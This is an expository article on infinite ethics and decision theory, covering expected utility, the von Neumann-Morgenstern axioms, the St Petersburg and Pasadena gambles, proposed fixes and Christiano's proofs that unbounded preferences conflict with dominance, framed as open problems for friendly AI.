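# Infinite ethics and infinite decision theory as research topics for friendly AI

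## Utility, expectation and three kinds of infinity

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. For each option, an agent assigns a number to every possible outcome, weights each number by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the largest total. This procedure gives an answer for ordinary choices, such as whether to buy insurance, but it can fail to give one when the numbers have no upper limit, when a total is infinite or undefined, or when the world already contains infinite good and bad. Infinite decision theory studies how these failures affect an agent's choices, and infinite ethics studies the corresponding failures in judging how good a whole world is. From about 2007, people who wanted to work out how to build "friendly AI", a powerful AI with goals that are good for people, took up both as research problems,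 and some donors considered funding the work.

### Expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each; many writers say "lottery" or "prospect" instead. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over all its outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

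The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Leaving it at home gives a 0.6 chance of getting wet, with utility 0, and a 0.4 chance of walking dry with free hands, with utility 10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with utility 5, so the expected utility is 5 and the walker should take the umbrella.

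The best choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, not only on the order of the outcomes. Suppose getting wet has utility 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking free and dry 8. The walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, while taking it has 4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The unit and zero point do not matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which option is best, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days is warmer.

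Utility differs from money because each further ducat matters less to someone who has many. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man can therefore sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper cannot. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of what the agent prefers, and a few, such as the philosopher John Broome, treat it as a measure of how good an outcome is objectively. Neither reading requires utility to be pleasure or self-interest. The formula is the same on both, which is one reason the same problems arise in decision theory and ethics.

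### What the axioms guarantee

One traditional argument for multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results appeals to the long run. Over many repetitions of a gamble, the average gain will very probably be close to the expected utility. But people make some choices, such as choosing a career, only once or twice, and this form of the argument requires the expected utility to be finite.

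John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a more influential answer in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences between gambles and laid down conditions on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, lists four:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
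- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some probability mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the agent's preference between them as it was.

An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles exactly as if by expected utility, for some utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* gives the full proof, which constructs the utilities and shows where infinite ones could arise. The construction assigns utility 1 to a good outcome S and 0 to a bad outcome R. For an outcome B in between, its utility is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between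 B for certain and a gamble that yields S with that probability and R otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. For an outcome T that is better than S, the construction uses the probability *a* at which a gamble that yields T with probability *a* and R otherwise is just as good as S for certain. T then has utility 1/*a*, so if *a* is one in a thousand, T has utility 1,000.

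If T is infinitely good, any nonzero chance of it is better than S for certain. No probability then makes a gamble on T exactly as good as S, so continuity fails. The theorem can assign every outcome a real number only because continuity rules out outcomes of infinite value.

The standard theorem also covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Extending it to gambles with infinitely many requires stronger or additional axioms, as the HET Website notes, and the difficulty again comes from continuity. Some writers on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of friendly AI took place, noticed this gap. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* proposes the name "extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis" for the claim that a rational agent should maximise expected utility for these gambles too. The claim is a hypothesis because the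 finite theorem does not prove it, though it may make it attractive.

### Unbounded utility, infinite expectation, infinite outcomes

People often run together three situations that involve infinity in different ways.

Utility can be unbounded, lacking an upper or lower limit, even if every outcome has finite utility. For example, if an agent values each extra happy year as much as the last, a life of *n* happy years has utility *n*, so utility has no maximum even though every life is finite. If the utility were instead *n*/(*n* + 1), more years would still always be better, but utility would be bounded because it would never reach 1. Unbounded utility does not by itself conflict with the theorem, since a gamble with finitely many outcomes still has a finite expected utility. But many people find one of its consequences odd. T's utility in the construction above was 1/*a*, so if utilities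 rise without limit, then for any chance *a*, however small, some outcome is good enough that it is worth giving up S for a chance *a* of getting it.

An endless list of options creates a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on infinity describes John Pollock's example of Ever-better wine, which improves for as long as the bottle stays shut. Whenever the owner opens it, waiting longer would have been better, but never opening it is worst of all. Maximisation fails because no option is best. The example involves no uncertainty, and the problem arises even if the wine's quality has an upper limit that it approaches but never reaches.

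A gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes can have infinite expected utility if utility is unbounded, even when every payout is finite. The classic case is the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on flip *n*. Each possible result adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit.

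Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that this gamble is better than every finite prize but worse than every infinite one, so it is a mistake to write its value as ∞ and treat it like an infinite prize. They assume that an agent prefers one option to another whenever it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. A version of the gamble that pays nothing after the first *n* flips is worth *n*, and the full gamble is better than that version, so it is better than every finite prize. But the gamble is certain to pay out something finite, so an agent who already owns something worth more than any finite amount would be foolish to swap it for the gamble. It follows that no outcome is worth exactly as much as the gamble.

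Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for cultivating belief in God, involves a single outcome of infinite value. If God exists and you have wagered for God, you gain salvation, which has infinite utility. Every other combination has finite utility. If the probability *p* that God exists is above zero, wagering for God has expected utility *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞, where *f* is the finite utility of having wagered for a God who does not exist. Wagering against God has finite expected utility. The infinity comes from the utility function rather than from a sum of infinitely many terms, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not allow a utility function to take infinite values.

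Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, distinguish a single bearer of infinite value from a collection of bearers who each have finite value but whose total is infinite. A soul in heaven would be an example of the first, and a universe with infinitely many inhabitants would be an example of the second. The second kind raises its own problems for comparing whole worlds.

### Why ordinary infinity cannot rank options

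An obvious fix is to let the utility function take ∞ as a value. The extended real numbers, which are the real numbers together with +∞ and −∞, allow this. Their rules are simple but cause serious problems for decision-making. Adding any finite number to ∞ gives ∞, as does multiplying ∞ by any positive finite number, so ∞ + 1 = ∞ and half of ∞ is ∞.

Some sums, such as ∞ − ∞, are undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why, using quantities that grow without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero. Both 1/*x*² and 2 + 1/*x*² do so, and the first minus the second is always −2. But 1/*x*⁴ also grows without limit, and 1/*x*² − 1/*x*⁴ tends to −∞. So ∞ − ∞ could stand for −2, −∞ or anything else.

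Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that if wagering for God has infinite expected utility, so does every other act. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Your expected utility is half of ∞ plus something finite, which is ∞, the same as if you had wagered for God outright. The same holds if you wager only if a die lands six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. Even if you have a beer instead, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God, so having the beer has infinite expected utility too. Pascal's argument was meant to work for any probability above zero, which is why it extends to every other act. All acts then tie, and practical reasoning becomes useless. Hájek takes this as a refutation either of decision theory or of using infinite utilities in it in this naive way.

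George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing whichever act makes the infinite prize most probable, which favours an outright wager over a coin toss. The rule is sensible, but it is an addition to expected utility theory, and it doesn't help when two acts give the same chance of the prize and one of them also saves a life. Those two still tie, since ∞ + 1 = ∞. Pascal accepted this part of the arithmetic, writing that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it".

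Infinitely bad outcomes create a further problem, because an act with some chance of an infinite good and some chance of an infinite evil has an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The agent cannot even judge such an act equal to another. If every available act has some chance of both, expected utility cannot rank any of them.

The problem may lie more in the number system than in the idea of infinite value. *Evaluating the Infinite* argues that it does, because the extended reals are not rich enough to represent the comparisons people want to make. Other systems, such as the hyperreals, contain infinite numbers that get bigger when one adds 1.

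### Friendly AI and the maximising machine

In the early 2000s these puzzles found an audience among people working on friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. It was published by the Singularity Institute, a research charity founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky expected such a system to improve itself far beyond human ability, perhaps within weeks or hours, and wrote that the consequences of success or failure could be arbitrarily large. In the document's simplest picture of a choice, action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so the system does A.

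Later writing in the same circle replaced "desirability" with the vocabulary of decision theory. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, had in mind a future AI whose goals take the form of a utility function over states of affairs, and they set it apart from the reward-seeking learning programs of their day. (Whether today's AI systems have anything of the sort is a separate question.)

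One reason for the picture was theoretical. *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms that anyone who tries to steer the future in a consistent direction must maximise expected utility. In 2013 MIRI called this the consensus recommendation for choice under uncertainty, though it added that no real agent could carry out the full calculation. The "must" is too strong, because the standard theorem applies only to agents that accept all four axioms, and only to finite gambles. It also shows only that these agents' preferences can be represented by a utility function, not that the agents contain one.

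The other reason was practical and does not depend on the theorem. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems from the Singularity Institute era, discusses the suggestion that an AI without a utility function, or with one that humans cannot inspect, would be hard to predict and therefore hard to certify as friendly. It leaves open whether some other design could be safe. Designers could at least read and reason about an explicit function before switching the machine on.

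A machine given an explicit utility function will apply it as written. Muehlhauser and Helm compared a powerful AI to a "Golem Genie", which has immense power and follows its instructions literally, without common sense. A person who hears that two options are both infinitely good can still save the drowning child, but a program that only compares expected utilities would find a tie or an undefined quantity, and what it did next would depend on whatever its programmers had happened to write for that case. For people who hoped to write the function, infinity was therefore a gap in the specification. Muehlhauser and Helm set infinite universes aside in a footnote for simplicity, while *So You Want to Save the World* listed how to assess value in an infinite universe as an unsolved problem.

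## Gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined

### The St Petersburg gamble

The St Petersburg gamble gives 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss *n*, so its expected utility is the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …. An agent that maximises expected utility should therefore give up any finite amount of utility for one turn, even though it has a three in four chance of winning at most 4 units. Such an agent prefers the gamble to every prize it offers, so it would trade whatever it won for another turn. The philosopher James Joyce thought this preference absurd.

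If the agent has only a half chance of getting to play, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … becomes 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which is also infinite. If every prize doubles instead, the sum becomes 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which is infinite too. Expected utility therefore ranks all three gambles equal. *Evaluating the Infinite* points out that these ties break rules that hardly anyone would give up for finite gambles, such as preferring a larger chance of the better of two things. Expected utility also ranks the philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd gamble equal to St Petersburg, even though Petrograd pays one unit more wherever the first heads falls.

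The puzzle began with money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version with a die in 1713, Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728, and Daniel Bernoulli published his solution in the journal of the St Petersburg academy in 1738. Both solutions relied on the diminishing value of extra money. Suppose heads on toss *n* pays 2ⁿ ducats and the utility of a sum of money is its natural logarithm. The prize on toss *n* then has utility *n* × 0.693, and the expected utility is

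0.693 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 0.693 × 2 = 1.386.

The gamble's expected utility is the logarithm of 4, so a player with no other money should value it as much as 4 ducats for certain. Cramér used the square root instead of the logarithm and started the prizes at one coin, which makes the gamble worth about 2.9 coins.

The logarithm solves the problem only for those particular prizes. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back. If the first heads on toss *n* pays *e* raised to the power 2ⁿ, the first four prizes are about 7 ducats, 55 ducats, 2,981 ducats and 8.9 million ducats. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is infinite again. The same can happen with any other utility function for money that rises without limit, because some sum of money is always large enough to give the next prize the utility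 it needs. Modern versions state the prizes directly in utility and leave open what they consist of, so only a limit on utility itself keeps the expected utility finite.

Doubting that anyone could pay such prizes isn't enough to dismiss the gamble. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers it "a liar" who pretends to have an indefinitely large bank. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson noticed that to dismiss the gamble on these grounds, the agent would have to be certain that the offer is false. If the agent gives the offer even one chance in a trillion of being honest, its expected utility is a trillionth of infinity, which is still infinity.

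### The Pasadena gamble

Expected utility ranks the St Petersburg gamble above every finite prize. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) describes a gamble that expected utility cannot rank at all. In this Pasadena gamble, a coin is again tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* units when *n* is odd and loses 2ⁿ/*n* units when *n* is even. The Altadena gamble pays one unit more in every case.

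| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Pasadena payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 | −32/3 |
| Probability × Pasadena payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 |
| Altadena payoff | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 | −29/3 |

Added from left to right, the Pasadena terms give 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Now add the same terms in a different order, taking one gain and then two losses each time:

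1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term of the original appears here exactly once. Combining each gain with the loss that follows it turns the series into

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Each term is half the matching term of the original series, so the total is now about 0.347.

Adding the terms in a different order can change the total. The gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and the losses alone add up to minus infinity. We can get a total of 100 by adding gains until the running total passes 100, then losses until it falls below 100, and repeating these two steps forever. The running total converges to 100 because the gains and losses never run out and the terms shrink towards zero. A series is conditionally convergent if it has a finite sum in the given order but the absolute values of its terms add up to infinity. By Bernhard Riemann's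 rearrangement theorem, reordering such a series can produce any total, including ∞ and −∞.

The order in which the tosses happen does not seem to justify adding up the terms of the expected utility in that order. Nover and Hájek ask the reader to imagine a stack of cards, each giving the payoff for one possible result. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the player still faces the same chances of the same payoffs, so the gamble's value can hardly have changed. The gamble also doesn't need a series of tosses. A dart that lands at random on a line from 0 to 1 has probability 1/2 of hitting the first half, 1/4 of hitting the next quarter, and so on, so a single throw could settle the result. Decision theorists therefore normally count an expected utility as defined only if its sum is the same in every order, and by that standard the Pasadena gamble has none.

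Although nobody is likely to be offered the Pasadena gamble, accepting that it has no value causes problems for ordinary choices, as the St Petersburg gamble does. Hájek and Smithson describe someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food for dinner. If that person gives even a tiny probability to ending up in the Pasadena gamble after either meal, both expected utilities become undefined and the theory can't rank the meals. A similar problem arises without uncertainty. Martin Peterson imagined an infinite population whose members have utilities 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, so its total utility depends on the order in which one counts the people.

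Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena however the coin lands, so it should clearly rank higher. But expected utility can't rank them, because it is undefined for both games. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, cite a result by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms even allow an agent to prefer Pasadena. The axioms therefore need some addition to rule out a choice that is certain to leave the agent worse off.

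### Ranking gambles by their differences

Colyvan proposed in 2008 that an agent should compare gambles directly instead of valuing each one separately. For each possible result, subtract what gamble B pays from what gamble A pays, multiply the difference by the probability of that result, and add:

REU(A, B) = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

This sum is the relative expectation of A over B, and the agent should choose A if it is positive. For Altadena over Pasadena, every difference is 1, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Petrograd beats St Petersburg by 1 in the same way.

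Relative expectations can also rank two gambles when neither always pays more than the other. Suppose a variant of Petrograd pays one unit more than St Petersburg unless the first heads comes on toss 100, in which case it pays one unit less. Its relative expectation over St Petersburg is 1 − 2 × (1/2)¹⁰⁰, just under 1.

But the method depends on matching the two gambles result by result. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham considers the case where Altadena and Pasadena use different coins. Each result of the first coin can then occur with any result of the second. The positive payoff differences, weighted by probability, add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so the relative expectation is undefined. That is hard to accept, because each gamble still has the same payoffs and probabilities. The method also fails when the agent's choice affects the probabilities,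 and when the choice is between Pasadena and doing nothing, since the differences are then just the Pasadena payoffs.

Peterson found another pair of gambles for which it fails. Both pay the St Petersburg prizes, but one adds a free St Petersburg gamble if the first heads comes on toss 2, and the other adds it if the first heads comes on toss 3. The first is plainly better, since it gives a 1/4 chance of the bonus rather than 1/8. Yet the difference in expected utility between the first and the second is ∞ if heads first comes on toss 2 and −∞ if it first comes on toss 3, so the sum of the differences is undefined.

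Meacham's own method matches payoffs by rank. Each gamble is represented as a strip of length 1 divided among its outcomes, from worst to best, with each outcome taking up a length equal to its probability. The method then compares the utilities at each point along the two strips. Altadena is one unit higher than Pasadena at every point, whether the gambles use one coin or two, so it is better by 1. The method also works when the agent's choice affects the probabilities, because each strip uses the probabilities that follow from choosing that gamble. It still can't compare Pasadena with doing nothing, because the gains and the losses each have an infinite sum.

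### Weak expectations

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, finds a value for the Pasadena gamble by considering what happens when someone plays it many times. For any margin around 0.693, such as 0.01, the average payoff per play will almost certainly fall within that margin if the number of plays is large enough. The number with this property is called the gamble's weak expectation, after the weak law of large numbers. Altadena's weak expectation is about 1.693, so it ranks above Pasadena, and doing nothing ranks below both. Where a finite expected utility exists, the weak expectation equals it.

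For an ordinary gamble, the average payoff also converges if play continues forever, but for the Pasadena game it does not. Easwaran proved that in an endless run of plays, the average will with probability 1 rise above any given number at some point and fall below it at another. A player who can stop whenever they like can therefore be almost certain of any profit they want, whatever the price per play. But a player who must fix a large number of plays in advance, and pays slightly more than 0.693 for each, will almost certainly lose money. Easwaran argued that this second fact should also guide someone who plays only once.

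That step from many plays to one is questionable. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena gamble to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Sprenger and Heesen doubt that it settles even the value of many plays. "Almost certainly" means that the agent ignores some outcomes because their combined probability is tiny. But ignoring only a tiny set of the worst averages leaves an infinite expected value, and ignoring only a tiny set of the best leaves an expected value of minus infinity. The defender has to ignore extremes evenly on both sides, and Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes from the start which outcomes may be left out. I think this objection succeeds, because the problem of the dropped cards returns, except that the value now depends on which outcomes are ignored instead of the order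 in which they are added.

Some similar gambles have no weak expectation. In Paul Bartha's Arroyo gamble, the player wins 2 units with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/6, wins 4 with probability 1/12, and so on. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, just as in Pasadena, but very large payoffs are more common in Arroyo. In a million plays of Pasadena, the chance that at least one play wins or loses more than a million units is about 6 per cent, and the chance of a payoff larger than the number of plays keeps falling as that number grows. In a million plays of Arroyo, the chance is about 63 per cent, and it stays near that level in longer runs. One such payoff shifts the average by more than a unit, so the average never becomes reliably close to any one value.

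In 2014 Easwaran described a stronger method that does give Arroyo a value. It adds up only the outcomes whose utility lies between −*n* and *n*, then takes the limit of the total as *n* grows. The order of the outcomes no longer matters, because the size of each payoff determines when it enters the sum. Pasadena again gets 0.693. The method needs a further condition, because for some gambles adding the same constant to every payoff changes the result by the wrong amount or leaves no result at all. Easwaran had no principled argument that agents ought to use the method, and so remained agnostic about whether they should.

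Meacham applies this cut-off method to differences between gambles matched by rank, so the combined theory ranks Altadena above Pasadena and Pasadena above doing nothing. The theory also covers a case, adapted from Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, in which the running total moves back and forth between 1 and 2 forever. Although the total never approaches a single number, Meacham thinks the gamble is worth playing because the total stays above zero.

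Even this theory can't compare some gambles. Suppose the player plays St Petersburg for its usual prize, then flips a second fair coin to win or lose double that prize. Neither Meacham's theory nor Easwaran's cut-off method can compare this gamble with doing nothing. It isn't obvious that this comparison has a right answer. But Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, argues that proposed extensions of expected utility often give no ranking even where the correct one seems obvious.

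### Equal chances, unequal values

In 2009, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane described a more basic difficulty with unbounded utilities. Most decision theorists assume that two gambles are equally good if they give the same probabilities of the same utilities. For example, a bet on heads with a fair coin should be as good as the same bet on tails. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *Some results about unbounded expected utilities* that this assumption conflicts with another that looks just as plausible.

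Toss one coin until the first heads, on toss *n*, and toss a second fair coin once. Three gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |
| Z | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |

Z is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. X and Y offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so an agent that cares only about the prizes and their probabilities must be indifferent between all three.

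If the agent is indifferent between X and Z, swapping Z for X should be worth nothing to it. Swapping another Z for Y should also be worth nothing, and so should both swaps together. But together the swaps give the agent X + Y and take away 2Z, a gain of 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 − 2 × 2ⁿ = 2 however the second coin lands. The agent has therefore valued a certain gain of 2 units at nothing.

Schervish and colleagues conclude that the value of such gambles can't depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes. This gives up a central assumption of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which treats a gamble as nothing more than a set of outcomes with probabilities, and so treats X and Z as the same gamble. The later paper *When No Price Is Right* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2022) uses nonstandard numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small ones, to represent preferences that ordinary numbers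 can't.

Some of the difficulty remains even when every expected utility is finite. Suppose the first gamble pays *n* units when the first heads comes on toss *n*. The second pays *n* + 1 if the extra coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and the third does the reverse. All three give the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and each has an ordinary expected utility of 2. The second and third together always pay 2 more than the first. Valuing each gamble at 2 is consistent with this, but so is valuing them at 10, 4 and 8, since 4 + 8 − 10 = 2. Bruno de Finetti's standard of coherence, which forbids bets that together are certain to lose at least some fixed amount, permits these unequal values. To exclude them, one must also assume that the value of an unbounded gamble is the limit of the values of versions with its large prizes cut off.

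Meacham keeps the rule that gambles with the same chances of the same prizes are equally good, and accepts the strange result that an agent must refuse in advance a double-or-nothing bet that will look fair later. After the St Petersburg gamble has paid out, betting the prize double or nothing on a fair coin has the same expected utility as keeping it, whatever the prize is. But agreeing to that bet before the first toss gives a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. The St Petersburg gamble alone is better, because it gives a 1/2 chance of 2 instead of 0 and otherwise the same chances of the same prizes.

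Meacham's defence is that infinitely many fair bets can together be unfair. Someone who starts with one unit and repeatedly stakes everything they have on double or nothing makes a fair bet each time, but if they never stop, they end up with nothing with probability 1. So an agent has reason to doubt the rule that replacing a prize with a fair bet on it never makes a gamble worse, at least when the gamble has infinitely many prizes to replace.

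Meacham avoids the contradiction with X, Y and Z by distinguishing having no preference between two options from finding them equally good. Swapping Z for X gains 2ⁿ if the second coin lands heads and changes the agent's payoff by 2 − 2ⁿ if it lands tails. The possible gains and losses are both unlimited, and the swap's expected value is undefined. The agent can have no preference between swapping and doing nothing without valuing the swap at exactly zero, so two such swaps can add up to a guaranteed gain without contradiction. This solution requires giving up von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom.

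## Why unbounded preferences conflict with dominance

Meacham keeps unbounded utility by giving up completeness. This does not get around a 2022 proof by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, because the proof does not rely on completeness, transitivity or a utility function. For the same reason, a better way of adding up infinite sums cannot get around it either.

### A gamble that is better than itself

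Christiano starts from a relation "worse than" between gambles and shows that it cannot have all three of these properties:

- Antisymmetry: two gambles are never each worse than the other.
- Unbounded preferences: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless sequence X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, … in which each outcome is worse than an even chance of the next one or X₀. The baseline X₀ is itself worse than an even chance of X₁ or X₀.
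- Dominance: if every part of one mixture of gambles is worse than the matching part of another, the first mixture is worse. This applies to mixtures with infinitely many parts.

Someone who values each extra happy year as much as the last has unbounded preferences in this sense. Let X₀ be no extra years, and let the later outcomes be 1, 3, 9, 27 years and so on. This person prefers an even chance of 3 years or nothing to 1 year for certain, an even chance of 9 years or nothing to 3 years for certain, and so on without end.

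Now take the gamble

G = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

The table divides G into parts in two ways. In the regrouped version, "X₀ or X₁" means an even chance of each.

| Probability of the part | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, one outcome at a time | X₀ | X₁ | X₂ | X₄ |
| Average years | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| G, regrouped | X₀ or X₁ | X₀ or X₂ | X₀ or X₄ | X₀ or X₈ |
| Average years | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

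Both versions give every outcome the same probability. In the regrouped version, X₁ appears only in the first part, with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and X₂ only in the second, with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛. X₀ appears in every part, with total probability ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. But each regrouped part is better than the part above it, so by dominance the regrouped gamble is better than G. Since the two are the same gamble, G is better than itself, which violates antisymmetry.

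The outcomes don't have to double in value. Suppose each is only slightly worse than a 99 per cent chance of the next. A gamble that gives X₀ a probability of 1/100, and each later outcome 99/100 of the probability of the one before it, regroups in the same way and leads to the same contradiction. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* gives a closely related argument. The proof requires the agent to have preferences about every gamble, including G, so it does not apply to an agent whose beliefs rule out such gambles.

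### Outcomes that get both better and worse

One could give up dominance by saying that G is infinitely good and that infinitely good gambles can't be compared. Christiano's second proof shows why this isn't enough if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad.

Suppose the outcomes alternate between better and worse than X₀, each more than twice as important as the one before. They might be 1 happy year, 3 miserable years, 9 happy years, 27 miserable years and so on, where a miserable year is as bad as a happy one is good. The gamble H gives these outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on.

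We can first group the outcomes in pairs, matching the 1 happy year with the 3 miserable ones, the 9 happy years with the 27 miserable ones, and so on. In each pair the good outcome is twice as likely as the bad one, but the bad one matters three times as much. The first pair is a ⅔ chance of +1 and a ⅓ chance of −3, which averages −⅓. The second averages −3. Every pair is worse than X₀, so H consists entirely of parts worse than X₀.

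We can also leave the 1 happy year by itself and pair the 3 miserable years with the 9 happy ones, the 27 miserable years with the 81 happy ones, and so on. These pairs average +1, +9 and so on, and the single happy year is better than X₀. H therefore also consists entirely of parts better than X₀.

This argument uses only a principle weaker than dominance, which Christiano calls weak dominance. Under this principle, a mixture of gambles that are all better than some fixed outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Weak dominance makes H both better and worse than X₀. Treating H and X₀ as incomparable would also violate weak dominance, which requires a ranking. The proof makes comparisons only with X₀, which can be as ordinary as no extra years of life, so it never compares two infinitely good gambles with each other.

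Christiano later became more willing to give up even weak dominance, and added a version based on indifference. If an agent finds each of a series of gambles exactly as good as X, it should find any mixture of them exactly as good as X. Let the outcomes be worth exactly +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on. In the first pairing every pair is worth exactly 0, so the whole gamble should be worth 0. In the second, the pairs are again worth 0, but a half chance of +1 is left over, so the gamble should be worth more than 0. (This version does assume transitivity, and that a chance of something better is an improvement.)

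### What an agent with these preferences would do

Russell and Isaacs reach a similar conclusion by asking how such an agent would behave. They begin with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If one of a finite list of possibilities must be true, and you would prefer A to B whichever it turned out to be, then you should prefer A to B now. Russell and Isaacs extend this to infinite lists, which they call the countable sure-thing principle.

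The St Petersburg gamble violates the countable principle. Suppose A and B are tickets for separate St Petersburg gambles, each with its own coin. Any prize from A will be finite, and an unplayed B ticket is better than any finite prize. So B is better than A given any result of A, and by the same reasoning A is better than B given any result of B. By the countable principle, each ticket is then better than the other. Schervish and colleagues could escape Christiano's first proof by denying that G and its regrouped version must be equally good just because their probabilities match. That reply does not work here, because this argument does not depend on A and B being equally good.

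Russell and Isaacs use the example of Lin to show what happens to someone who drops the principle. Lin values every dollar equally and owns ticket A. A stranger offers her ticket B and $100 for it, but the round trip to make the trade costs $50. Lin prefers B plus $50 to A, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever B had paid, so staying home would have left her $50 better off in every case.

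Lin could avoid this by predicting her own refusal, but predicting her choices can also lose her money. Suppose the stranger plans to visit her, tell her what A has paid, and then offer her B in exchange for that payout plus $100. Lin knows that she will accept whatever she hears. But before she hears anything, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays $50 to cancel the meeting. She could instead have listened, refused the swap and kept both A and her $50. She has paid to avoid free information, which an ordinary maximiser of expected utility never does in such idealised cases. She would also reject the advice of a friend who shared her beliefs and values but knew one more fact.

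These preferences also allow money pumps, series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leave it worse off overall. In a simple case described by Christiano, an agent plays a St Petersburg gamble and sees its prize, then a trader offers to exchange the prize for a 50% chance of playing a new gamble. The agent accepts whatever the prize is, because even a 50% chance of playing has infinite expected utility. In effect, it has exchanged a whole St Petersburg gamble for a 50% chance of one, which it could have foreseen before the first toss. The trader could also charge a fee of any finite size.

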